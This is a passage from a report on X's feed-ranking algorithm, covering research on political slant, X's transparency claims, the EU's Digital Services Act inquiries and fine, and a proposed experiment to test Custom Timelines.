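Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a paid checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 feed no longer uses those multipliers, but its ranking model still receives the author's verification status. The code doesn't show whether that status raises a post's score, lowers it or has almost no effect.

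Earlier systems also showed evidence of a political slant. Bekavac and Mayer cite Twitter's own study, which found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries, and a test with automated accounts during the 2024 US election, in which new users' default feeds leaned right. Gauthier and colleagues note that Twitter's feed favored right-wing posts well before Musk bought the company. This makes it more plausible that a slant can arise without the owner wanting one.

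But Wiedemann presents no measurements of the new model and made the argument seven months before X published the weights. The weights penalize posts that a user is likely to report or mute, which could reduce the reach of some of the insulting posts Wiedemann has in mind. Whether the penalties are large enough depends on Phoenix's predictions. X could test this by giving the live model similar posts by left-wing and right-wing authors and comparing the scores for the same readers.

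X answers such criticism by saying that people can inspect the system themselves. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, Musk promised that anyone could work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X has published much more since then and offers Under the Hood, which lets some users download totals of the labels on their posts.

X has a fairly strong case on transparency compared with its competitors. It made its 2023 release voluntarily, and Bekavac and Mayer describe it as the first by a very large platform in such detail. Li and Gao could not have built their simulation without it. But Musk's promise overstates X's openness as long as the live model remains unpublished.

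Under the Hood can't show whether Phoenix ranks conservative posts above liberal ones. If many users shared their files, researchers could check, for example, whether X labels one political group's posts more often. That comparison would be reliable only if those users resembled X's other users.

### The European inquiry

The European Commission is investigating whether X has dealt properly with the risks of its recommendations, including the move to Grok. The EU's Digital Services Act, which the inquiry falls under, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to public debate and elections.

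The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. On January 26, 2026, it extended the part about recommendations and opened a separate inquiry into Grok that covers the sexualized images, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the extension covers X's "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system". PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the extension the same way.

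The Commission had probably not reached even preliminary findings on X's recommendations by early November, because officials described its November 6 preliminary findings against TikTok as the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The Commission objected that TikTok's feed responds to a user's interest in a harmful subject by showing more of it, and X might face a similar objection.

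Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual risk reports X has produced under the act and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. This omission may become a problem for X. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough connected to it that X should have assessed it. The article, from December 3, treats the separate Grok inquiry as still undecided.

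In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in another case under the same law, over the design of its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X is asking an EU court to annul the decision, and the US government applied in September to support X's challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The outcome could affect how easily researchers get the data to study ranking, though the case itself is not about ranking.

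### How to test Custom Timelines

None of the studies described here tested Custom Timelines. Comparing people who use the feeds with people who don't would be a poor substitute for an experiment, because subscribers who pin a politics feed were probably already more interested in politics.

Researchers could pay for subscriptions and randomly assign people to three groups. The first would use only For You, the second would also use a Custom Timeline on an assigned topic, and the third would get posts on the same topic, newest first. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of X's ranking from the effect of reading more about the topic.

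The researchers would need to record which accounts people began to follow, since the 2023 feed seems to have had a lasting effect through those new follows. They would also need to record the posts, to count how many were off topic and how many different authors wrote them. Gauthier and colleagues recorded posts with a browser extension on desktop computers, but X launched Custom Timelines in its phone apps and has given no date for a web version. Participants might have to record their screens, unless X agreed to supply the data.
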